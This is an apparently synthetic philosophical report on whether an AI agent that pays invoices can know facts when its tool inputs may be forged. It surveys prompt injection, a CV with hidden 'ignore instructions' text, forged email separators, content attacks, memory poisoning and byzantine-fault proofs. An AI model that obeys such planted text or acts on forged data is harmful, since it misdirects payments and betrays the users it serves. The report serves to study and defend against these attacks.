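# Can an AI agent know facts about the world when its inputs may be fabricated?

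## How an AI agent comes to believe something, and what knowledge would add

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment service, reading what they return, and acting on it. Companies use agents to answer mail, write software and pay bills. Training gives an agent little of the information it needs for a particular job, so it has to look things up. Other people wrote what it finds, and some of them may have written it to deceive.

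Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how it differs from a lucky guess, and whether anyone has it. It usually considers people, who can look around a room, remember last week and take a friend's word. An agent of the kind described here has only text, which a stranger may have forged. Can it know anything about the world this way? If it often can't, when may it act on what it reads? Sceptics answer no to the first question. Other philosophers think the answer depends on how easily the agent could have been mistaken, how reliably it forms beliefs, or whether it has a right to trust what others tell it.

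### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company gives its agent an invoice for 20,000 pounds and tells it to pay. The invoice names the supplier but gives no bank account. The agent can search the web, open pages and make payments.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle. The software around the model keeps a running text called the context, which at first holds only the system prompt, where the developer describes the tools and sets rules of conduct. The software adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model, which returns a decision, in this case to search for the supplier's bank details. The software runs the search, adds the results to the context and sends everything again. The model then picks a page to open, and the software adds the page's text to the context. The page gives the supplier's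 account as ending in 4417. On the next pass the model calls the payment tool with that number, and when the tool reports success, the model writes a closing message to the user. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to withstand attack, points out that only the tool results bring in text from outside, while everything else in the context comes from parties the agent has reason to trust.

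A language model receives the number 4417 and the order to pay in the same sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It computes the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), it writes by adding a probable token to the end of the sequence and feeding the longer sequence back in. Developers divide the sequence with tags that mark who is speaking. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the model should respond to text under the user's tag, trust text under the tag for its own reasoning, and treat text under the tool tag as outside material to incorporate but never obey.

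However, the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and whether a model follows them depends on its training. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the ranking of system prompt over user over tool output as a behavioural expectation, "not an architectural guarantee". Ye and colleagues find that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on the tag around it.

### Commands and lies

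This lack of a boundary makes prompt injection possible, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by specifying in advance which part of a query is a command, so that the database engine can never execute the rest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers slightly more hope. Although it reports that labels and delimiters make no hard boundary, it lists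 approaches researchers might still try, including separate typed regions within the context and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in a tool result would not work, because some are legitimate. For example, *RAISED* mentions a site that asks for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox.

A thief who wants the 20,000 pounds could hide a command on a web page, or he could just publish a page with the wrong account number. Schlichtkrull (2025) named the second approach in *Attacks by Content*, and compares two advertisements that an agent might meet while shopping for a flight. Both offer tickets for 100 pounds. One also tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is a command. The other promises to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. That promise contains no command,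 so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch it, and its wording is the same whether the offer is real or a swindle. In a content attack, as this report will call it, the attacker succeeds by getting the agent to believe something.

Choi and colleagues describe an attack that falls between these. The attacker sends an email whose body contains an imitation of the punctuation that separates messages in the agent's context, followed by a false sender line. The mail tool treats this as the body of one email, but the model reads two emails, the second apparently from Alice. A slightly simplified version of their notation shows how this differs from ordinary prompt injection. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the tools generate (such as the sender's address), U the data that outsiders can write (such as the email's body) and A the attacker's text. ‖ means that one text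 is inside another, and ≈ means that the model gives nearly the same output.

Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U‖A) ≈ LLM(I‖A, T, U)

Data injection: LLM(I, T, U‖A) ≈ LLM(I, T‖A, U)

In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as an order and drops the user's task. In data injection, it continues the user's task but mistakes the attacker's text for a record from its own tools. Choi and colleagues class both as prompt injection, although the forged email contains no command and works because it is credible.

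An attack that uses a simple false web page requires neither equation. The attacker's text stays in U, and the model correctly reads it as text from a stranger's web page but believes it. The rule behind the tool tag doesn't prevent this, because an agent could follow no instructions from the page and still send the money to the wrong account. In experiments, agents have both followed attackers' commands and believed their lies, but only the lies raise a question about knowledge that would remain even if agents perfectly obeyed the right people.

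### Whether the agent believes anything

Once the agent has opened the page, we would naturally say it believes that the supplier's account ends in 4417. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. According to Millière and Buckner's survey of the debate, some call the idea a category error that comes from treating machines as people, while milder skeptics accept talk of belief as a useful fiction.

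At the opposite extreme from them, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. They then argue that mental states are linked. On their view, anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. If ChatGPT does understand and answer questions, these links imply that it also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

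Cappelen and Dever argue that a model can learn new facts through testimony, in reply to the objection that it has no senses and therefore no evidence, justification or knowledge. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of their car and later asks what it is, ChatGPT's evidence is what the user said. They don't extend this account to everything in the training data, because a model in training does not yet understand English, and testimony has to be understood to be evidence. For claims learned in training, they suggest, more tentatively, that the model believes a claim because training has given it a disposition to make that claim, and that the disposition also serves as its evidence, much as a native speaker's feel for grammar is evidence about which sentences are grammatical.

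The account number is like the car example because the agent gets it from a page in its context, so Cappelen and Dever's simpler story applies. But their argument does not settle whether the agent knows the number. It depends on the agent answering reliably, and a forger tries to make the answers unreliable by exploiting an agent's trust in whatever page it opens.

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, proposes an engineered concept of knowledge for language models, meaning one designed for a purpose. Traditional analysis instead tries to describe the concept people already have. On the engineering approach, finding a standard that would serve the people who depend on a model matters more than determining whether the model meets the human standard.

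Deflationary views don't rely on the agent having a mind. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that language models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as knowledge claims. On this view, a model that says a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, without access to the tracking data, has made an unjustified assertion whatever goes on inside it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* examines the idea that models only pass information on, as printing presses do, and finds it hard to reconcile with cases where a model coins a new name for a new thing. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the most radical position, that the words a model produces mean nothing because they lack the right intentions behind them. It still grants that people can gain true beliefs, and sometimes knowledge, from reading them.

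There are also practical doubts. Researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which statements the model represents as true. Millière and Buckner report that such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe. An agent looking up a bank account should change its belief when the page changes, but it would be more worrying if the belief changed because someone reworded the question.

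A functional sense of belief is enough for asking whether an agent has knowledge. The agent believes that the account ends in 4417 if it asserts this, reasons from it and acts on it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly holds that an explicit inner representation of a claim might be enough for believing it but is not required. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that dispositionalist theories in philosophy define belief by its connection with behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories allow language agents to have beliefs, but concedes that a form of functionalism that bases its definition of belief on how human minds in particular work may not.

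A reader who sides with DeVilling can replace "the agent's belief" with "the agent's output" throughout and lose little. An output can still be true by luck, the process behind it can still have a good or bad record, and a company still has to decide whether to let money move based on it. Credit is harder to restate in terms of outputs, because if getting the number right is a success that comes from skill, something must have that skill, and this reader will have to look for it in the designers or in the system as a whole.

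### Being right by luck

Suppose the agent correctly believes that the account ends in 4417. Being true is not enough to make this belief knowledge. An agent that skipped the search and made up four digits that happened to be right would also have a true belief, but nobody would say it knew the number. Philosophers long thought that a true belief counts as knowledge if it is justified, meaning that the believer has good reasons for it.

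In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion was true and he had good reasons for it, but he didn't know it, because his reasons were about Jones and he was right only by luck. Such examples are now called Gettier cases, and much work in epistemology since has tried to specify the kind of luck that keeps a true belief from being knowledge.

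The payment case allows more than one kind. In each version below, the agent opens a page that lists the account number as ending in 4417, and 4417 is correct.

| Version | The circumstances |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nobody forges anything. |
| Crowded | The agent opens the genuine page. Of the ten pages it could as easily have opened, the other nine are forgeries, each with a different number. |
| Near miss | The agent opens the genuine page. A forger had a false one ready, but by chance the search engine did not index it. |
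| Idle attacker | The agent opens the genuine page. Someone could forge it but has no motive to. |
| Forged but true | The page is a forgery. The forger copied the right number to win trust and means to swap it later. |

The forged-but-true version is the closest to Gettier's story. The agent wrongly takes the page to be the supplier's, and the number on it is correct only because showing the correct number suits a thief for now. In the crowded version, the supplier published the correct number, the agent read it where the supplier put it, and every step from the fact to the belief went as it should. If the agent still doesn't know the number, the reason is the nine other pages, which it never opened.

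Philosophers discuss such mishaps, which could have happened but did not, in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is the way they are. To say that it could have rained yesterday is to say that in some possible world it did. Talking this way does not require believing that the other worlds exist. A world is nearer to the actual one the less it differs from it. A world in which the agent opened the next page on the list is very near, while one in which nobody ever invented banks is far away.

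In the crowded version, the agent takes a false number from a forged page in most of the nearest possible worlds. In the near miss, the actual world differs by a single search index entry from one where the agent could find a false page. The clean version has no such world close by. The idle attacker is harder to place. The world with the forged page is close if we measure by the few minutes of typing needed to create it, but it may be remote if we measure by what the people involved want, since the attacker has no reason to forge the page. Two proposed conditions on knowledge, safety and sensitivity, depend on such comparisons, so it matters a good deal which measure is right.

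Suppose the search results also look alike in all the versions. Then the agent's context contains the same tokens in each, so the model computes the same probabilities and has the same grounds for the payment. If the agent knows the number in the clean version but not in the crowded one, nothing in its context marks the difference. It could look further, and Cappelen and Dever hold that more testimony can ease a doubt about the testimony one already has. In the crowded version, a second page would contradict the first, which would at least warn the agent. In the forged-but-true version, the supplier's real page would agree with the forgery, and the agent would trust the forger's page more than before.

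## The case that the agent can never know

A genuine page and a forged one can put the same tokens into the agent's context. A sceptic concludes that the agent doesn't know the account number even when the page is genuine. An old version of this argument involves a brain in a vat, wired to a computer that feeds it the signals a body would send. The brain seems to see a room and a pair of hands. Nothing in an ordinary person's experience rules out being such a brain, so the sceptic reasons that nobody knows they aren't one. Anyone who knew they had hands could work out that they weren't a handless brain in a vat, so the sceptic concludes that nobody knows they have hands either.

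Most people dismiss this, partly because such a vat would be an enormous engineering project and nobody has built one. A vat for a language model is much easier to build, because everything the agent learns about the supplier reaches it as text, and whoever controls the software around the model can write that text.

### A theorem about faulty machines

Computer scientists met the sceptic's problem while designing distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate by sending one another messages. Some machines may break or be taken over by attackers. In the worst case, called a byzantine fault, a machine may do anything, including sending the others false messages and misrecording what has happened to it. Designers want to work out what each machine can know, because they usually assume that a machine must know a condition holds before it can act on it.

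Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019), in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such a system by its runs. A run is one complete history, moment by moment, of what every machine did and what really happened to it. At time t in run r, machine a has a local state, rₐ(t), which is the list of everything it has recorded so far. The list may be wrong. Only the environment, the part of the model that stands for the laws of the system, chance and any adversary, keeps an accurate record. Machine a knows a claim φ if φ is true in every run that would have left it with the same list:

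(r, t) ⊨ Kₐφ if and only if (r′, t′) ⊨ φ for every run r′ and time t′ with rₐ(t) = r′ₐ(t′)

Here ⊨ means that the claim on its right is true at the point on its left, and Kₐ means "a knows that". In the payment case, the list is the agent's context, which contains the invoice, the search, the results and the page showing 4417. The agent knows that the account ends in 4417 if the account ends in 4417 in every possible run that would have produced this same context. The definition doesn't require reasons, confidence or a mind, so even a reader who doubts that language models believe anything can apply it.

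To allow for deception, Kuznets and colleagues give every real event a fake counterpart that leaves the same entry on the machine's list. They call a machine gullible if the environment can, in any round, replace whatever would have happened to it with any set of faults. They call it delayable if the environment can make it sit out a round. Let f be the largest number of machines that may be faulty in one run. Their Theorem 12 applies when f is at least 1, machine a is gullible, every other machine is delayable, and any permitted beginning of a run can continue into a complete one. Then, for every event o that a might observe, the following hold at all times in all runs:

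¬Kₐ occurred(o)

¬Kₐ correctₐ

Machine a never knows that the event really occurred or that it is itself working correctly, even in runs where every machine works perfectly. Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* that the mere possibility of faulty machines is enough to prevent sound machines from having this knowledge. Fruzsa (2024) concludes in *Agents’ Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that machines in such systems cannot reach ordinary knowledge in most cases of interest.

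### Building the false run

The proof turns the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment into a method for constructing a deceptive run that matches a genuine one. In the version of the payment case without forgery, the agent searches, opens the supplier's genuine page and records the number. To show that the agent doesn't know the page arrived, we need a second run that leaves the same record although no page arrived.

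1. Start the second run where the first one started, with the system prompt and the invoice already in the context.
2. Make every other machine sit out every round. The search engine does nothing and the supplier's server sends nothing. The theorem permits this because the other machines are delayable.
3. In the round where the agent really searched, let it do nothing but record a search. In the round where the results really came back, let a fake event write the same results into its record. Treat the page and its number in the same way. The theorem permits this because the agent is gullible.
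4. Count the faulty machines. The paying agent is the only one, so the run stays within the limit f.

The two records match entry by entry. The agent knows something only if it is true in every run with a matching record. No page arrived in this run, so the agent doesn't know that one did. The agent is also faulty in this run, so it doesn't know that it is working correctly. The same method works for records of any length. Opening a second page or asking the bank to confirm the number would only add entries that could also be faked.

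Strictly, the theorem covers events, not standing facts such as an account number. To extend it to the number, the sceptic must also assume a possible run in which the supplier's account ends in something else, say 9052, which is hard to deny. If that run contains the same fake record, the agent doesn't know that the account ends in 4417.

The agent still knows what its record contains, in this case a page that gives 4417, because the record is the same in all matching runs. Traditional sceptics similarly allow that a brain in a vat knows how things seem to it. Kuznets and colleagues point out that a machine can also sometimes discover that it is faulty by comparing its recorded actions with its program. If the program never pays before searching and the record shows a payment first, something has gone wrong. But a machine can't establish from any record that it is sound. This check also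 works less well for a language model, which chooses its steps by probability and could have produced almost any record.

Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, extended the analysis to machines with perfect clocks and found that they still cannot rule out the vat. Clocks and a limit on delays let a machine distinguish a message that nobody sent from one that is slow, because a message that hasn't come by the deadline isn't coming. But in the payment case, the false run can keep to the real timetable, with each fake page appearing at the second when the real one did.

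### Belief and hope in place of knowledge

Systems that tolerate byzantine faults exist, and they work, so their machines must be acting on something weaker than knowledge. The computer scientist Yoram Moses proposed a candidate in 1988, which he and Yoav Shoham later called belief as defeasible knowledge:

Bₐφ := Kₐ(correctₐ → φ)

Machine a believes φ if φ is true in every matching run in which a is working correctly. This excludes the vat runs, because a is faulty in all of them, so in the clean version the agent believes that a page arrived. Believing φ in this technical sense does not imply that the agent asserts φ or is confident in it. Every machine believes that it is working correctly, because the definition only considers runs in which it is. A machine can believe falsehoods only if it is faulty.

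Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, argues that belief of this kind is enough to act on. When a sound machine acts on it, the condition for acting holds. A faulty machine may do anything whatever rule it is given, so there is no harm in using a rule that works only for sound machines. This is sensible where many machines do the same job and the sound ones can outvote the faulty ones. It is little help to a company with a single agent in charge of payments, because the company cares a great deal about what that agent does when it is faulty.

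Belief also falls short of the account number. The agent can believe that it received the page, but some matching runs contain a perfectly sound agent and a forged page. We need to ask what anyone can learn from a message whose sender may be lying. Kuznets's answer is a weaker notion called hope. For a source s, such as the website,

Hₛφ := correctₛ → Bₛφ

Either the source is sound and believed φ before it sent the message, or it is faulty and the message carries no information. Kuznets shows that these two cases together are equivalent to Hₛφ, so the message conveys exactly hope. From the page, the agent may conclude that the site, if sound, believes the account ends in 4417. Since a sound source's beliefs are true, the agent could conclude that the account does end in 4417 if it also had the premise that the site is sound. The forger is counting on the agent to assume that premise. There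 are ways to justify it when the number of liars is limited. According to *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023), a machine can gain belief from enough chains of messages with no machine in common.

Kuznets compares hope to asking an acquaintance about their son Florian when one isn't sure that the boy's name is Florian. In *A New Hope*, van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets (2022) observe that, under the formal notion of hope, a faulty machine hopes for everything, including contradictions, because a conditional that begins "if this machine is correct" is automatically true of a faulty machine. They use this to define a correct machine as one that does not hope for a contradiction.

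None of these weaker notions becomes knowledge just because the claim is true. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) studies machines that spread information by calling one another, with at most one faulty call. It finds that even under this limit, a machine can have a correct belief without knowledge, because it may not know that the belief is correct. Gettier's Smith was in much the same position when he was right by luck about the ten coins.

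### Corrupted agents and lying sources

In the vat run, the agent itself is broken. But a working agent can also receive false information, for example when a thief publishes a page with a false number and the agent accurately records the page it really received. Kuznets and colleagues handle this situation with a second construction, in which the agent works correctly throughout.

They show that a sound machine can believe that an event occurred only if a chain of messages leads from the event to that machine through sound machines alone. (For a sound machine, hope and belief are equivalent.) If every chain passes through a faulty machine, there is a false run in which the event never happens. In that run, the machines cut off behind the faulty ones send nothing, and the faulty ones send the same messages as in the real run. The agent therefore receives the same messages and makes the same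 entries in both runs.

The forged-but-true version of the payment case fits this pattern. The supplier published its number, 4417, a forger copied it, and the agent read the copy. In a matching run, the supplier published nothing and the forger made up 4417. So even though the agent works perfectly and has the right number, it doesn't even believe, in the technical sense, that the supplier published it.

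An AI agent whose context an attacker has poisoned usually resembles the sound machine with lying sources. If it reads a false web page, its context accurately records what the browsing tool returned. Choi and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify, a forged email that the model reads as two emails. If the agent's record is the tokens in its context, the record is accurate, because the mail tool returned exactly those tokens, and the source is lying. If the record is instead the model's interpretation of those tokens, it contains a message from Alice that she never sent, which is a fake event like those in the vat. An attacker who controls the software around the model can build the vat itself by inserting the results of tool calls that never ran. An attacker who can edit the notes an agent keeps between sessions can give it false memories of its own decisions, which byzantine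 machines can also have.

What the agent can know depends on which kind of attack is possible. If its developers could guarantee that the software only adds what the tools really returned, the vat runs would no longer be possible, and the agent would know that it had received a page giving the number as 4417. It still wouldn't know that the number was right, because the page could be a forgery, and in the payment case relying on a forged page could cost 20,000 pounds.

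### Whether an attacker can always build a convincing context

A similar argument applies to what an agent should do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, begin with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the conditions for sharing it, such as consent. A laboratory may send a patient's results to her doctor but not to her employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to any action an agent takes because of something it has read. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a good reason to act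 if it is true, but a forger can write the same statement.

Suppose the company forbids its agent from paying into a supplier's new account unless the supplier's finance director has confirmed the change. A thief can forge the confirmation, but if the company forbids all payments to new accounts, it stops paying suppliers who really have changed banks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that every fixed policy faces this dilemma. For any forbidden action, an attacker can supply a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such details will reject some true ones. An agent that has correctly identified the sender and the terms must still judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can influence that judgement too, for example by warning that an important client is about to leave.

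They present this general argument as an informal one. In an appendix, they prove something narrower. Let w⁺ be a situation in which paying is right and w⁻ one in which an attacker has made it wrong. Assume that the agent, after every check it can make, observes exactly the same thing in both. Whatever its policy, it must then pay with the same probability p in both. In w⁻ it pays the thief with probability p, and in w⁺ it turns away the honest supplier with probability 1 − p. Since

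p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of these errors has a probability of one half or more. An agent that pays nine times in ten on such evidence will pay the thief nine times in ten. A more intelligent model would do no better, because it would have no difference between the two situations to detect.

The proof is correct and nearly trivial. The only difficulty is the assumption that the two situations look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to have shown that such a pair exists in every deployment, and they note that a trusted verifier who told the agent whether the action was appropriate would remove the ambiguity. They expect the problem to persist because an attacker can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

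That is a weak reason in the payment case. A thief can invent any number of stories to explain a new account number, but the agent can rule them all out with a single check if it can ask the supplier through a channel the thief doesn't control. The argument is stronger for a loosely defined job, such as looking after someone's mail, where no one check settles what the agent ought to do. As a claim about all agents and all tasks, it is plausible but unproven.

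Theorem 12 doesn't have this gap, since Kuznets and colleagues prove that every record has a matching false run. They can prove this because they assume the agent is gullible, meaning that an attacker can fake anything it might record, including the verifier's answer.

### The fallibilist reply

Fallibilists hold that people can know things on evidence that doesn't rule out every possibility of error. Most of us would say that a visitor who sees a striped animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure knows it is a zebra, even without checking that it isn't a painted mule. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in 1970 to argue that knowledge requires evidence against only the relevant alternatives, and painted mules aren't relevant at an ordinary zoo. David Lewis later held that a person who knows something must have eliminated every possibility of error except those we may properly ignore. Most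 epistemologists today are fallibilists of some kind, since rejecting fallibilism would mean that people know hardly anything.

A fallibilist can accept every step in the proof of Theorem 12 and still reject the definition of knowledge it starts from. The definition requires truth in every matching run, however remote. A run in which every other machine falls silent while a fake internet plays to a single agent counts as much as one in which the search engine put a different page first. Suppose we write N(r) for the runs that are relevant to r, and change the definition accordingly:

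(r, t) ⊨ Kₐφ if and only if (r′, t′) ⊨ φ for every run r′ in N(r) and time t′ with rₐ(t) = r′ₐ(t′)

If N(r) leaves out the vat runs, the proof fails. Computer scientists already leave out some runs for their own purposes. They cap the number of faulty machines at f, and setting f to zero rules out the vats. Moses's definition of belief leaves out every run in which the machine itself is faulty. Kuznets remarks that the fewer possibilities an agent considers, the more it knows. Engineers who must guarantee that a system never fails have good reason to count every run, but that doesn't make theirs the right definition of knowledge. Their definition also implies that the accountant who paid the company's invoices before the agent arrived never knew a supplier's account number.

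This reply defeats the claim that an agent can never know anything from what it reads, provided that the sceptic's possibilities are far-fetched. For AI agents some of them are not, because researchers put agents into something very like a vat whenever they test them with invented material. In one experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write thousands of office emails and showed them to models that had a tool for sending replies. In one of the emails, Lina Davis, a finance coordinator, asks Alex about an expense report for March. Lina, Alex and the report are all invented. People would find the sceptic harder to dismiss if they learned that scientists routinely gave brains in vats a life just like theirs. A fallibilist can answer that tests on other copies of a model don't threaten the knowledge of an agent that a company really has connected to its bank, much as other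 people's hallucinations don't stop anyone from seeing. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on which possibilities are relevant to this agent on this occasion.

Fallibilism also doesn't soften the trade-off between paying thieves and refusing honest suppliers, because that trade-off doesn't depend on how knowledge is defined. The agent may know the number when the page is genuine, but if a forged page would look the same to it after all its checks, it will pay the thief as readily as it would pay the supplier.

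Forged web pages are far more common than brains in vats. In the crowded version of the payment case, the agent could just as easily have opened any of nine forgeries, and a fallibilist who declared all nine irrelevant would attribute knowledge far too easily. The fallibilist therefore needs a rule for choosing N(r) that excludes the silent internet but includes the nine forgeries.

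## Safety and sensitivity: two tests of whether a belief is true by luck

Sensitivity and safety are two rules a fallibilist can use to decide which possible errors matter. A belief is sensitive if the agent would not hold it in the nearest possible worlds where it is false. A belief is safe if it is true in the nearby worlds where the agent holds it. The two tests are similar, but they lead to different conclusions about whether an agent can know that a page it has read is genuine.

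### Sensitivity and adherence

Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity in 1981, in a chapter that *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988) reprints in shortened form. On his account, a person knows a claim p if p is true, the person believes p, and two conditionals hold:

Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

Adherence: p □→ B(p)

Here ¬ means "not", B(p) means that the person believes p, and A □→ C means that if A were true, C would be true. Roughly, such a conditional is true when C holds in all the nearest possible worlds where A holds, whether or not it holds in more distant ones.

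Sensitivity explains why Gettier's Smith lacked knowledge. If the man who got the job had not had ten coins in his pocket, Smith would still have believed that the man did, because Smith was thinking of Jones's pocket.

Nozick's adherence condition requires that the person believe p across a range of nearby worlds where p is true. If only the actual world counted, the condition would add nothing, since p is true there and the person already believes it. Nozick borrows an example from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed and the first editions report it, but then every newspaper falsely denies the story. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. According to Nozick, he doesn't know that the dictator is dead, because he would have believed the denials if he had come across them, as everyone else did.

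Both conditions need a further restriction. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, retells Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees her grandson and can tell that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have hidden this from her, and she would still have believed he was well. Surely she knows that he is well, although her belief fails sensitivity as stated. Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the method by which she formed the belief. If Uₘ means that the person uses method m to settle whether p, and Bₘ(p) means that the person believes p by that method, the conditions become:

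Sensitivity: (¬p and Uₘ) □→ ¬Bₘ(p)

Adherence: (p and Uₘ) □→ Bₘ(p)

The grandmother's method is looking at the boy. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

### Three versions of safety

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed reversing the sensitivity conditional:

Safety: Bₘ(p) □→ p

Safety and sensitivity are not equivalent, although reversing either conditional and negating both halves gives the other. In elementary logic that change preserves a conditional's meaning, but it doesn't for conditionals about what would have happened. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. Even if Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone, it doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed at home if Olga had, because he might have stayed away to avoid her.

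Like adherence, safety has to cover a range of nearby worlds, or every true belief would pass. In Sosa's version, the belief must not be false in any of them. Duncan Pritchard's version is more lenient because he derives it from an account of luck. Someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, so Pritchard gives the most weight to errors in the nearest worlds. In his version, a belief is safe if it is true in all the very nearest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in most of the other nearby ones. If the only forged page were so far down the search results that the agent would have to make several unusual choices to reach it, Pritchard could still say that the agent knows the number.

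Timothy Williamson holds that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. In his fullest formulation, similar cases include those where the person believes a slightly different claim on a slightly different basis. He thinks we have to decide whether two cases are similar enough partly by asking whether the person knows, so he doesn't offer this condition as a test. *Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) points out that this circularity makes counterexamples impossible. The circularity also makes the condition useless to a company that wants to find out whether its agent knows something.

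### The fake barns

Philosophers often test these conditions on the story of Henry, who is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. Unknown to him, the area is full of papier-mâché imitations that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to have looked at the only real one. The usual verdict is that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. The crowded version of the payment case, in which nine of the ten pages are forgeries, has the same structure.

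Safety appears to explain the verdict, because Henry could easily have looked at an imitation and falsely believed that there was a barn in front of him. But suppose he looks at the real barn and thinks, "That is a barn." That same building could hardly have been made of papier-mâché, so this belief could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that safety rules out this belief as knowledge only if we also count the false beliefs Henry might have formed about other buildings.

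Philosophers disagree about whether Henry's belief is sensitive. Nozick argues that if the thing in the field were not a barn, in such a region it might well be an imitation, and Henry would still take it for a barn. Others, including Saul Kripke, think that if the farmer had not built the barn, the field would be empty and Henry would not believe there was a barn in it. The story as usually told doesn't settle what would be in the field instead of the barn.

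Not everyone accepts that Henry lacks knowledge. In a 2014 study, David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter, Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery presented fake-barn stories to members of the public. Participants were less inclined to attribute knowledge than in ordinary cases, but they generally still did, and adding more fakes to the story did not change their judgments. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found in 2016 that most of the professional epistemologists they surveyed also disagreed with the textbook verdict.

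These results weaken any theory supported mainly by its implication that Henry lacks knowledge. They matter less to the company. It would be running a nine in ten risk of paying a thief, whether or not we say that an agent that opened the genuine page by luck "knew" the number.

### Safety for a claim and safety for a question

In the crowded version, where the agent happens to open the one genuine page, its belief that the account ends in 4417 is sensitive. If the bank had given the supplier an account ending in 9052, the supplier's page would have shown 9052 and the forgeries would have shown other numbers. Barring a coincidence, the agent would not have believed 4417 whichever page it opened. But the belief fails adherence, because the account still ends in 4417 in the nearby worlds where the agent opens a forgery and believes some other number. The agent is like Harman's newspaper reader,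 who had the truth only because he missed the false reports.

The belief also meets Sosa's original safety condition. Only the genuine page shows 4417, so in every nearby world where the agent believes 4417 by this method, it has read the supplier's own page and the belief is true. The condition is meant to exclude luck, yet the belief meets it even though the agent had only one chance in ten of forming it. Henry's belief fails the condition because any imitation barn would have given him the same belief, that there was a barn in front of him, and it would have been false. Each forged page would instead have given the agent a false belief in a different number.

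*Global Safety* finds this fault in other cases. Paige uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and believes the answer on its screen, 156. The calculator is broken and shows numbers at random. Her belief could not have been false, since 12 times 13 is 156 in every possible world, but she obviously doesn't know it. Tom, who feels feverish, takes a thermometer at random from a box and reads 38.2 degrees, which is right. He doesn't know that all the other thermometers in the box are faulty. *Global Safety* proposes that we consider every answer a person could easily have reached in the same inquiry. For the payment case, this gives two different conditions:

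The agent's belief that the account ends in 4417 is *safe* if it is true in every nearby world where the agent uses this method and holds that belief.

*Safety for the question* means that the agent reaches a true answer in every nearby world where it uses this method to find out what the account ends in.

The crowded version passes safety for the claim and fails safety for the question.

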